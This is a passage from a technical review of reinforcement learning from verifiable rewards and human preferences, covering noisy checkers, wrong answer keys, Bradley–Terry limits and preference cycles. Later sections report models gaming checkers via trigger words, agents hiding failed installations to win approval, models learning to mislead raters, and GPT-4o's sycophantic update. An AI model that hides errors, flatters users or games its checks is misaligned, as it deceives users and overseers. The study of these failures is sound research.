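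The analysis of training dynamics is more sensitive to whether each response has its own parameter. Sinha and colleagues built a grid in which 35 paths led to outcome A and 7 to outcome B, with equal rewards. If every path starts out equally likely and has its own parameter, exact gradients keep A five times as likely as B. Their GRPO policy chose one step at a time, so different paths shared steps, and it ended up at A nearly 100 per cent of the time, even with an entropy bonus. To predict which meanings survive, we therefore need to know how training on one response affects others, which a tabular policy can't represent.

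*MaD-RL* (2026) points out that an entropy bonus can make responses more varied again but doesn't specify the proportions a developer wants. The paper's method rewards a model for producing different categories of response in chosen proportions. A developer using it has to decide beforehand which differences between responses matter.

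## Does noise in the feedback only slow learning down?

Bandit theory predicts that random errors in the feedback slow learning without changing the end result, as long as good responses still pass more often than bad ones. Experiments with random errors mostly support this. Errors that recur in the same place do more damage, and wrong entries in an answer key can lower accuracy even when most entries are right. Nearly all of this evidence comes from RLVR. The few available tests with flipped preference labels are compatible with the theory but narrower in scope.

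### One number for a noisy checker

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, sort the possible responses to a prompt into good and bad. A good response passes the checker with probability TPR, the true positive rate. A bad one passes with probability FPR, the false positive rate. The difference,

J = TPR − FPR,

is known as Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one that guesses, and negative for one that passes bad responses more often than good ones.

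Let p be the share of bad responses. The average reward is (1 − p)·TPR + p·FPR, which equals TPR − pJ. Subtracting this average from each group's pass rate gives the advantages:

good: pJ, bad: −(1 − p)J.

By the earlier gradient formula for a tabular softmax policy, the good response's parameter rises by p(1 − p)J and the bad one's falls by the same amount. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. The log odds of a bad response then change at the rate −2p(1 − p)J/σ, which gives

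dp/dt = −2J · p²(1 − p)²/σ.

Everything on the right-hand side apart from J is positive, so bad responses die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. Rad and colleagues show that this rule holds with many good and bad responses, though learning is slower when the probability is spread over more responses. The rule requires every bad response to have the same chance of passing.

Suppose the checker passes 20 per cent of bad responses and rejects 30 per cent of good ones. TPR is then 0.7, FPR is 0.2 and J is 0.5. If half of the responses are bad, the average reward is 0.45, and the average advantage is 0.25 for good responses and −0.25 for bad ones, compared with 0.5 and −0.5 for a perfect checker. Without the division by σ, training would take exactly twice as long as with a perfect checker.

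Noise causes a longer delay with division by σ. Going from 10 to 90 per cent good responses takes 2.4 times as long as with a perfect checker, and going from 90 to 99 per cent takes about six times as long. Once most responses are good, a perfect checker gives nearly identical rewards, so σ becomes small and dividing by it amplifies the remaining signal. A checker that rejects 30 per cent of good responses keeps σ large, so the division amplifies the signal less.

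With a KL penalty, noise changes where training ends up as well as how fast it gets there. The Gibbs formula uses the average reward of each response, and noise shrinks the difference in average reward between good and bad responses from 1 to J. The optimal policy is therefore the same as with a perfect checker and a penalty of β/J. If the reference model is right 10 per cent of the time and β = 0.25, the optimal policy is right 86 per cent of the time with a perfect checker but only 45 per cent of the time at J = 0.5. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) similarly proves that, with GRPO's normalised rewards and a KL penalty, noise always lowers the accuracy at which training settles.

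### Does the boundary appear in real training?

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems with GRPO and no KL penalty. They ran each program against unit tests, then reversed some of the results at random. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps. The model solved about 12.8 per cent of the validation problems at the first attempt before training, and this many afterwards:

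| J | False positives | False negatives | Solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The boundary was at J = 0, as the formula predicts. Accuracy barely changed there, rose for every positive J and collapsed at J = −0.1. The collapse was surprisingly severe for such a weak signal. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing model may write longer responses, which hit the length limit and score zero. This would add false negatives and lower J further.

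At J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The formula predicts this for a model that is usually wrong. When 87 per cent of responses are bad, J/σ is 1.55 if all the errors are false negatives and 0.68 if they are all false positives, so learning starts more than twice as fast with false negatives.

These runs don't show whether a model trained on noisy feedback would eventually reach the same performance as one trained on clean feedback. At J = 0.7, the model had made less than three quarters of the clean run's improvement when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues leave open whether it would have caught up with more training.

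Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found smaller losses with Qwen3 8B on short Python problems. Each time a problem came up, they reversed all the test results in its group of responses with probability f. A reversal flips the sign of every advantage in the group, so the average advantage is the true one multiplied by 1 − 2f, which is also the value of J. Late in training, the average score was within 1 point of the clean runs for f up to 20 per cent and about 2 points below at 30 per cent, although the confidence intervals allow larger losses. It fell substantially at 40 per cent, where J is still 0.2.

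J also did not fully account for the results in these experiments. At f = 10 per cent, reversing whole groups gave a final score of 0.883, almost the same as the clean score of 0.884. Reversing individual responses at the same rate gave 0.863, though there were only two runs with this kind of error. GRPO's normalisation treats the two kinds of error differently.

### When the answer key is wrong

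A checker that works perfectly can still give wrong rewards if the reference answer is wrong, and the same error recurs every time the prompt comes up.

Several studies have reported that models learn almost as well from wrong answers as from right ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked one of the datasets behind this claim, a set of supposedly incorrect answers written by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Eight of the 20 answers they sampled were correct. They then used GPT-5 Pro, an equivalence checker and manual inspection to find and remove the correct answers, which made up 16.4 per cent of the dataset.

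They then trained the same model on the 12,769 problems that remained. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on correct answers, 10.0 points lower on AIME problems and 8.5 points lower on AMC problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. As the share of wrong answers rose from 10 to 100 per cent, the average drop in score grew from 1.5 to 9.8 points, and every level of noise lowered scores. At 50 per cent wrong answers, none of five modified training algorithms consistently recovered the lost points, including one that received the true error rates.

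Real annotation errors were just as harmful. BIRD is a dataset of questions about databases, each paired with a query that is supposed to answer it. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples and found that 372 were wrong. They corrected these and trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on both the original and the corrected data. The models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original data.

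### Tolerance varies, and so do wrong answers

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that some models tolerate more noise. They replaced a share of the correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Most results stayed close to those of clean training when up to 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70 per cent wrong. Llama models got worse in those subjects at 50 per cent, as did Qwen models on graph puzzles.

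Llama's training reward in mathematics was nearly the same at every error rate, which suggests the model fitted wrong answers as easily as right ones. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to earlier training. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama on 52 billion more tokens of mathematical text and then on worked reasoning, it improved even when 70 per cent of the answers were wrong.

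These results conflict less with Zhu and Kang's than they seem to. A model trained with many wrong answers can keep improving and still finish several points lower than it would have with correct answers.

In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of wrong label. An active label is a wrong answer the model sometimes gives, so training can reinforce it. An inactive label is a wrong answer the model never gives, so every response is marked wrong and the model learns nothing from that prompt under GRPO. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems with each kind. The inactive labels were strings the model was unlikely to write, and the active labels were wrong answers from its latest attempts. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, where the untrained model scored 24.8.

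| Share of wrong answers | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | 44.5 | 38.7 | 36.1 | 36.8 | 36.2 |
| Active | 38.2 | 37.0 | 35.5 | 35.0 | 21.7 |

Active errors were worse than inactive ones at every level, and at 90 per cent they left the model worse than before training. Between 30 and 70 per cent, though, the gap between the two was under 2 points, so most of the harm in that range came from having fewer useful problems. The gap was larger on three benchmarks outside mathematics, where the averages at 50 per cent wrong were 57.2 with inactive errors and 49.1 with active ones.

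### Computing J for each prompt

Computing J separately for each prompt resolves much of the conflict between "noise is harmless" and "noise is destructive". On a prompt with a wrong reference answer, every correct response fails, so TPR is 0. A wrong response passes only if it matches the reference answer. If s is the share of the model's wrong responses that match, J = −s.

Suppose one prompt in ten has a wrong reference answer, which the model gives in 40 per cent of its mistakes on that prompt, and the other nine prompts are scored perfectly. J is −0.4 on the first prompt and 1 on the rest, for an average of 0.86. The average alone would suggest that learning slows slightly, but the negative J on the mislabelled prompt predicts that training will make the model worse at that prompt. In Plesner and colleagues' experiment with 10 per cent reversals, J was 0.8 on every prompt, because a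 problem reversed on one occasion was usually scored correctly on the next. Yang and colleagues' active errors have a negative J, and their inactive errors have a J of zero.

This is an inference from the formula, since none of these studies makes the calculation, though two come close. El Mansouri and colleagues give each prompt its own error rates, but they assume that J is positive for every prompt, which rules out wrong reference answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, concludes that the optimistic results concern random flips, while the pessimistic ones concern wrong labels that follow the model's own errors.

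The sign of J is also less decisive here than in the original derivation, because wrong answers no longer share one pass rate. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 5 per cent of the time, the key's wrong answer 5 per cent of the time and some other wrong answer 90 per cent of the time. J is slightly negative, but the correct answer still becomes more common at first because training reduces the most common wrong answer. The key's wrong answer gains faster and eventually takes over.

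Several results fit the calculation poorly. In one of Yang and colleagues' runs, half of the problems had active wrong labels, but the model's most frequent answer to those problems still became more accurate early on. They attribute this to the shared network, in which an update that helps on correctly labelled problems also helps on the others. They prove that correct answers can gain on wrong ones in this phase if the share of wrong labels is below

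γG꜀/(γG꜀ + Gₙ),

where γ measures how strongly the updates overlap, and G꜀ and Gₙ are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly and wrongly labelled problems. No such help exists in a bandit model that treats each prompt separately.

Gupta and Joshi also describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues that reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of questions. J is −1 on a question while its rewards are reversed, but Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent, close to the 75.9 per cent it reached without noise. Zhu and Kang used random numbers as reference answers. A model should rarely produce these numbers, so J should be near zero and training should have little effect, but accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. J for each prompt is therefore a better guide to what training reinforces on that prompt than to the final benchmark score.

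### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

A checker's errors can also depend on the response. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) trained models of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters to add and subtract decimals, and controlled which errors the checker made. Random errors mostly delayed learning, as the formula predicts. The researchers then made the checker accept any response that contained a particular word.

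When the word was "python", accuracy ended at 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent for clean training. The model learned to write Python-like code and invent its output. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3 per cent, because the model opened with the word and still did most of the arithmetic correctly. No reward exceeded 1 in either case, so this damage doesn't require the rare, enormous errors that cause catastrophic Goodhart.

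The bandit formula assumes that every bad response is equally likely to pass, and a trigger word breaks that assumption. J can be close to 1 at the start, when few bad responses contain the word, and fall towards 0 as the word spreads. Egashira and colleagues found that J predicted the outcome less well than how often the trigger appeared before training and whether responses containing it were more or less accurate than average. When those responses were less accurate, a frequent trigger led to collapse, while a rare one usually faded away.

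A low J at the start can also be misleading. In another test, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, so nearly all correct responses failed at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then learned the arithmetic, though later than usual.

Real checkers make both kinds of error. According to Gupta and Joshi, programs that compare answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones, often over formatting, while language models acting as judges mostly err by accepting wrong ones. In one training run they describe, the judge tended to accept phrases that introduce reasoning, and 94 per cent of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:".

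### Flipped preference labels

The algebra for random errors in human comparisons is similar. Suppose each label has a chance ε of coming out reversed, and let P be the probability that an error-free labeller prefers the better response. The recorded label then favours that response with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)P.

The factor 1 − 2ε is J for a checker with both error rates equal to ε. If ε is below one half, the better response still wins most of its comparisons, so enough data will reveal the right ranking. The amount needed can be large, because the information in a close comparison is proportional to the square of 1 − 2ε. Learning from labels with 40 per cent reversed takes about 25 times as many comparisons as learning from correct labels.

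Noise also shrinks the gaps between fitted rewards, and it shrinks larger gaps proportionally more. At ε = 0.2, a true reward gap of 1 looks like 0.57, and a true gap of 2 looks like 0.99. No gap can look larger than 1.39, the log odds of an 80 per cent win rate. The Bradley–Terry model requires gaps to add up, but two gaps of 0.57 make 1.14 rather than 0.99, so the noisy labels no longer fit the model exactly. Because the gaps are smaller, a policy trained with the same β will also move less far from its reference.

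*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) reports an experiment that reversed 40 per cent of the labels in a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Qwen-3-1.7B trained on this dataset with ordinary DPO still beat the original model 62.0 per cent of the time, as judged by GPT-5. When trained with a version of DPO that corrects for the noise, it won 71.0 per cent of the time. Three human judges gave similar figures on 100 examples, 62.6 and 67.6 per cent. As the theory predicts, training on labels that were only slightly more often right than wrong still improved the model.

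Labelling errors are unlikely to be evenly spread. Suppose labellers make mistakes on 10 per cent of ordinary comparisons, but on 70 per cent of those where the worse answer sounds more confident. If one comparison in six is of the second kind, the average error rate is only 20 per cent. But for that kind, 1 − 2ε is −0.4, so more data will train the reward model more firmly to favour confident-sounding answers. A wrong answer key has a similar effect, but labelling errors may spread further because a reward model applies what it has learned to new prompts.

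There is little direct evidence on this. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* also tested reversing preference labels with a probability that varied between examples. DPO's win rate was 68.7 per cent with an average of 20 per cent of labels reversed and 56.4 per cent with an average of 40 per cent, so training still helped overall. An average win rate can't show whether the model learned the wrong preference on the examples whose labels were most likely to be reversed.

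*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a correction for errors of this kind. In its model, the labeller first forms a true preference and then may record the opposite one, with a probability that depends on the example. The paper adjusts the Bradley–Terry loss to account for these flips. The correction assumes that each comparison has a true label to recover, which may not hold when raters disagree because they want different things.

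## Do human preferences fit a single reward?

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every comparison reflects one fixed reward. Human comparisons don't fit this assumption exactly. Preference cycles, which no reward can represent, seem to be uncommon when judges are reliable. Averaging over people who want different things is a more serious problem, because it can favour a response that most raters would reject in a direct comparison. A more general preference model can represent cycles, but it doesn't help when a policy has learned to mislead its raters.

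### When one response always wins

Suppose labellers always prefer response 1 to response 2. The Bradley–Terry formula gives response 1 a 100 per cent chance of winning only if its reward is infinitely higher. With an infinite gap, the Gibbs policy gives response 2 zero probability, whatever the value of β. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to show that the KL penalty weakens as preferences become more certain.

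A small sample can have the same effect, as in the earlier example of response D's one lucky win. If response 1's true win rate is 80 per cent, it still wins three out of three comparisons about half the time. Many datasets have only one label for each pair, so every observed win rate in them is 0 or 100 per cent.

The proposed remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), rewards a response for its probability of winning instead of its log odds of winning. A probability can't exceed 1, so the penalty still has an effect. If the two responses start out equally likely and response 1 always wins, the best policy under IPO picks it 62 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 99 per cent of the time at β = 0.1. DPO's optimum picks it every time at both values of β.

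Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested this only on bandits with three or four responses, and language models trained with DPO don't usually reach the extreme. For each pair, DPO minimises −log σ(βh), where h is how much training has raised the log ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other's. The strength of an update is proportional to β(1 − σ(βh)), which shrinks as h grows. It has fallen by about 90 per cent when h reaches 3 at β = 1, or 30 at β = 0.1. The result of a run of ordinary length therefore still depends on β, even though the eventual optimum doesn't.

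A milder form of overfitting does occur. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO and similar methods made models worse over a wide range of KL divergences, often before the end of the first pass through the data. This is consistent with the two-response example but has other possible causes, such as poor coverage.

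According to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, a separate reward model gives RLHF some protection because it underfits the labels in practice, which keeps the policy near its reference. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out a weakness in IPO, whose loss controls the ratio between the probabilities of two compared responses but not each probability itself. If the data compare only responses A and B, the loss doesn't depend on how much probability the policy gives to a third response, C.

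### Preferences that run in a circle

Suppose a third of raters rank three responses in the order A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No single reward can match all three majorities, because it would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, when there are no ties, a reward can match every majority choice if and only if the choices contain no such cycle. If raters compare each pair equally often, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to this example gives all three responses the same reward and predicts a 50 per cent win rate for every pair.

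Bradley–Terry can also fail when preferences contain no cycle, because it requires log odds to add up. If A beats B two thirds of the time and B beats C two thirds of the time, the model requires A to beat C exactly 80 per cent of the time. Ten responses have 45 pairwise win rates, but a reward has only nine free parameters to fit them, according to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026).

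Liu and colleagues estimate that about 6 per cent of all possible mixtures of raters produce a cycle among three responses. They also prove that, as the number of responses grows, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast, even if some responses are moderately more popular than others. They correctly conclude that reward models can't fully capture human preferences. But a single cycle among thousands of responses is enough to satisfy the theorem, so we can learn little from it about how accurate a reward model can be.

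Several experiments have measured how often cycles occur. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had professional designers compare images that four AI models had made from the same prompt, then looked for cycles in the majority choices of five designers. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had language models judge three chatbots' answers to the same instruction. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) tested newer judges on long answers to questions in *LFQA-HP-1M*. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) used a model judge called JEV to compare every pair in a set of 80 responses.

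| Judge | Items compared | Share with a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five designers | Four images per prompt | 6–15% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Three answers per instruction | 21–23% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Three answers per instruction | 4–8.5% |
| GPT-4o | Long answers | 4.7% |
| Llama-4 | Long answers | 12.2% |
| Gemini-2.5 | Long answers | 15.3% |
| JEV | Every group of three from 80 responses | 0.8% |

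The rates aren't directly comparable, partly because a set of four images contains four groups of three, any of which could form a cycle. Five designers ranking at random would produce a cycle on 21 per cent of prompts. Deciding each comparison by coin flip would produce a cycle in 25 per cent of groups of three, so GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better than chance. GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles most often when the three chatbots were about equally good.

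JEV's result shows why the theorem about large sets can mislead. JEV's choices contained 639 cycles among 82,160 groups of three, so over 99 per cent of the groups had a consistent order.

There is less evidence on people judging text. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) found a cycle among three chatbots in 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. In the same dataset, *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found no complete ordering of the models it selected, but GPT-4 beat each of the others. These votes compare models across many prompts, so they don't show how often people's preferences among responses to one prompt form a cycle.

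Some apparent cycles are noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people who saw the same comparison twice preferred the same response both times in 68 per cent of 75 cases. We would expect this rate if people chose their real favourite 80 per cent of the time. With that error rate on every pair, someone with a consistent ranking of three responses would appear to have a cycle 16 per cent of the time. We therefore need repeated labels to tell a real cycle from an accidental one.

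A single judge's preferences can also form a real cycle if the judge weighs several qualities. *ELSPR* (2025) gives an example with three answers that differ in rigour, vividness and richness. Each answer is best on one quality, second on another and worst on the third. A judge who prefers the answer that is better on two of the three qualities will therefore prefer the first answer to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, if they are numbered in the right order. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) similarly explains cycles in a model's choices as a mixture of several consistent orderings.

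Developers may treat cycles as errors to remove. The pipeline for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, corrects or gives less weight to labels that form a cycle and contradict a trusted reward model. This is sensible if careless labeling caused the cycle, but it discards information if real disagreement did.

### What averaging does to unlike raters

Raters can disagree sharply without producing a cycle. If 60 per cent of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A, there are two factions but no cycle in the majority's preferences. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues conclude from their low cycle rates that the designers shared a weak common taste and did not belong to rival factions, but low cycle rates alone do not rule out factions.

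| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank among 60% of raters | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Rank among 40% of raters | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Average win rate against the other two | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| Fitted Bradley–Terry reward | 0 | 0.31 | −1.24 |

Response A beats each of the others with 60 per cent of the vote, but response B gets the highest reward. When the reward model fits the data as well as it can, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If labellers compare every pair equally often, the response with the highest average win rate therefore gets the highest reward. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2024) showed that this makes reward modelling equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks candidates by their average performance against the others.

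The fitted rewards predict that B beats A 58 per cent of the time, but A actually wins 60 per cent of those comparisons. A weak KL penalty magnifies the error. If all three responses are equally likely under the reference policy and β = 0.1, the Gibbs policy picks B 95 per cent of the time.

The result also depends on which responses are in the data. Without C, which nobody ranks first, A would have the higher reward. A developer who collects more poor responses of one kind can therefore change which good response gets the highest reward.

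*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) treats the failure to choose A as a defect, because a majority prefers A to each alternative. But B may be the better compromise here, since every rater ranks it first or second, while 40 per cent rank A last.

The failure also depends on having several raters for each pair. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects majorities when a single person labels each pair. But the majority for each pair is then just that person's choice, which may differ from what most people would choose.

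Comparisons also record little about how strongly people feel. Suppose each person's benefit from a response lies between 0 and 1, and people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula after multiplying differences in benefit by 10. Ninety per cent of people get a benefit of 0.05 from response A and none from response B, while the other 10 per cent get 1 from B and none from A. B has the higher average benefit, at 0.10 against 0.045. The majority picks A only 62 per cent of the time, but A still wins 56 per cent of all comparisons, even though the minority picks B almost every time. A policy that maximises the fitted reward therefore picks A and achieves less than half the average benefit of B.

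In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) define distortion as the ratio of the best possible average benefit to the average benefit achieved, which is 2.2 here. They prove that without a KL penalty, the worst-case distortion of RLHF and DPO is at least about k, where k is the number that multiplies differences in benefit. With a penalty, it can grow exponentially in k or have no limit, depending on how the developer samples the pairs. These worst-case results don't measure the distortion in any actual preference dataset.

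Ordinary preference data may not reveal that raters disagree. If response A gets 60 per cent of the labels against B, 60 per cent of people might always prefer A, or everyone might pick A 60 per cent of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise comparisons can't identify the different types of rater, and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary.

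Siththaranjan and colleagues also found signs of this problem in real data. They trained reward models to predict a range of possible rewards for each response, using data in which some labellers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A wide range could indicate that the two groups disagreed, which a single average would hide. Taking this disagreement into account made chatbots less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

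### Replacing the reward with a game

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed dropping the reward. Their method trains a network to predict which of two responses people will prefer, which allows for cycles. It then seeks a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent:

max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′).

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, and it wins at least half the time against any other policy. In the three-group cycle, the equilibrium picks A, B and C a third of the time each. A policy that favoured one response would lose to an opponent that always picked the response that beats that favourite.

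With a KL penalty, Wang and colleagues write the equilibrium as a Gibbs policy that depends on itself:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(P(y beats π)/β).

A response's "reward" is now its chance of beating the policy's own responses, so it changes as the policy changes. In the example with two factions, if all three responses start equally likely and β = 0.1, the policy at equilibrium picks A about 64 per cent of the time, B 31 per cent and C 5 per cent. Win probabilities have a narrower range than Bradley–Terry rewards, so the same β is a stronger penalty.

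Liu and colleagues argue that the game can preserve minority preferences because, without a penalty, its equilibrium mixes several responses whenever no response has a majority against each of the others. When one response does have such a majority, that equilibrium always picks it. In the example with two factions, it always picks A, which 40 per cent of raters rank last, while the ordinary reward favours B.

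The game does have a better worst case for average benefit. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is at most about k/2, the best that any method can guarantee. But the game doesn't solve the problem of weak majorities. In the example where 10 per cent of people benefit greatly from B, A wins 56 per cent of comparisons, so the game picks A too.

The statistical theory for these games now resembles the theory for rewards. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, study preferences that depend on d features of each response and may contain cycles. They prove, for KL and many other penalties, that halving the error in the estimated preferences cuts the bound on the policy's loss to about a quarter once the error is small. Over T rounds, the total loss of a greedy learner therefore grows at most in proportion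 to d⁴(log T)²/β, up to smaller factors. The theorem requires the available responses to cover all the features. The bound also grows quickly with the number of features, since d⁴ is 100 million for 100 features. The result shows that learning without a reward is possible in principle, but we can't use it to predict how many labels a language model would need.

Some researchers report better models when they allow for cyclic preferences. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, combined an ordinary reward with a second term that can represent cycles. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, this improved the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 1.23 per cent. They then trained a policy by self-play, starting with the ordinary reward and gradually adding the cyclic term. The policy reached a length-adjusted win rate of 44.75 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0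 and did better than self-play with either kind of preference model alone.

These gains don't show that cycles in human preferences were holding the models back. The improvement on RewardBench 2 was notable on questions with several equally good answers, which involve ties rather than cycles. The training schedule changed along with the preference model. AlpacaEval normally uses GPT-4-Turbo as its judge, and Xu and colleagues found few cycles in that model's choices.

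### Raters who can be misled

Human choices are the standard of quality in both the reward and the game. That standard fails if raters can't see something important. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models raters who see only part of what an AI system did and judge it by what they believe happened.

For example, suppose an agent installs a program, and the rater sees only the final log. A successful installation is worth 2, and a failure with a visible error is worth 0. A failure with a hidden error is worth −1, because the user will wrongly rely on the program. If the rater believes 90 per cent of clean logs come from successful installations, a clean log has an expected value of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7.

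On a task where the agent can't succeed, hiding the error therefore gets a reward of 1.7 and reporting it gets 0. At β = 0.25, the Gibbs policy multiplies the odds of hiding the error by about 900. With the true values, it would divide them by 55. Extra labels don't help, because they only measure the rater's belief more precisely.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They also describe overjustification, in which a policy sacrifices real quality to make its good behaviour more visible, for example by producing long logs that the user doesn't want. They prove that RLHF leads to at least one of the two under certain conditions. If the developer knows what raters saw and how they formed their beliefs, the comparisons sometimes determine the true reward, up to a constant. In the installation example the comparisons can't do this, because successful installations and hidden failures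 look the same to raters, so the comparisons give only one value for both.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with people. They trained language models on reading comprehension and programming, then asked people to judge the answers within a time limit. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points in reading comprehension and 18 points in programming.

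This result differs from the random label noise in the previous section because training changed the error rate. Suppose raters accept 80 per cent of correct answers, and the share of wrong answers they accept rises from 40 to 64 per cent. J, the difference between the two rates, then falls from 0.4 to 0.16. The feedback becomes less informative as the policy gets better at gaining approval. A fixed reward can't represent this change, and a developer who measured rater accuracy only before training would miss it.

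Raters can also reward the wrong behavior even when they see all the relevant information. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, making it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with them too readily, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model had done well in automated evaluations and in tests with a small number of users, although some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a specific test for sycophancy.

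The update combined several changes, so the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. The ratings were also judgements of single responses, not comparisons. But the positive user tests suggest the model was good at getting immediate approval, so a more flexible formula for predicting that approval would not have fixed the problem.

### How good does the ranking need to be?

Defenders of Bradley–Terry can reply that a reward model only has to be good enough to tell better responses from worse ones. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves that when no reward fits the data, training still finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the data in KL divergence. How efficiently training does this depends on how decisive the comparisons are and how well they connect the responses to each other.

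The evidence from model judges supports this defence. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's choices over all instructions, the cycles in its preferences disappeared from the overall ranking of 20 chatbots. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to comparisons between every pair of chatbots also brought that ranking closer to the one from human votes in Chatbot Arena, raising the rank correlation from 95.0 to 96.4 per cent.

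Inconsistent choices also tend to occur when the options are close. When JEV gave its choice a probability below one half, changing the order of the options reversed that choice in 37 per cent of pairs. It never reversed its choice in the 12,103 pairs where that probability was above 95 per cent. People may also often see little difference in quality between responses. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), at least two thirds of raters accepted more than one response on 79 per cent of 107 prompts. Ranking two acceptable responses in the wrong order usually does little harm.

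A good ranking is enough for best-of-n sampling, but the Gibbs policy also depends on the size of the reward gaps, and the evidence that a single reward can capture these is weaker. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, Bradley–Terry requires A to beat C at least as often as the higher of those two win rates. JEV's choices met this condition in only 80 per cent of cases, although A beat C more often than not in 98 per cent. A reward model trained on such choices could get nearly every ranking right and still lead the policy to produce responses in the wrong proportions.

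The defence also assumes that the developer wants the ranking in the data. When raters form two factions, a perfect fit to average win rates still does not show that 60 per cent of them prefer A to B. Hidden errors make the raters' own ranking wrong. To correct either problem, a developer needs to know who made each choice, or what the rater could see.

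## What changes when all prompts and responses share one network?

The bandit model assumes that responses are independent, and language models break this assumption more plainly than any other. An update on one response also changes how the model answers other prompts. This can carry a skill from one training problem to thousands of new ones, make a preferred response less likely, or spread misconduct beyond the task where it was rewarded. Bandit mathematics can still help if we treat whole behaviours as the arms, but it doesn't predict how far a change will spread.

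### How an update spreads

The simplest policy with shared parameters is

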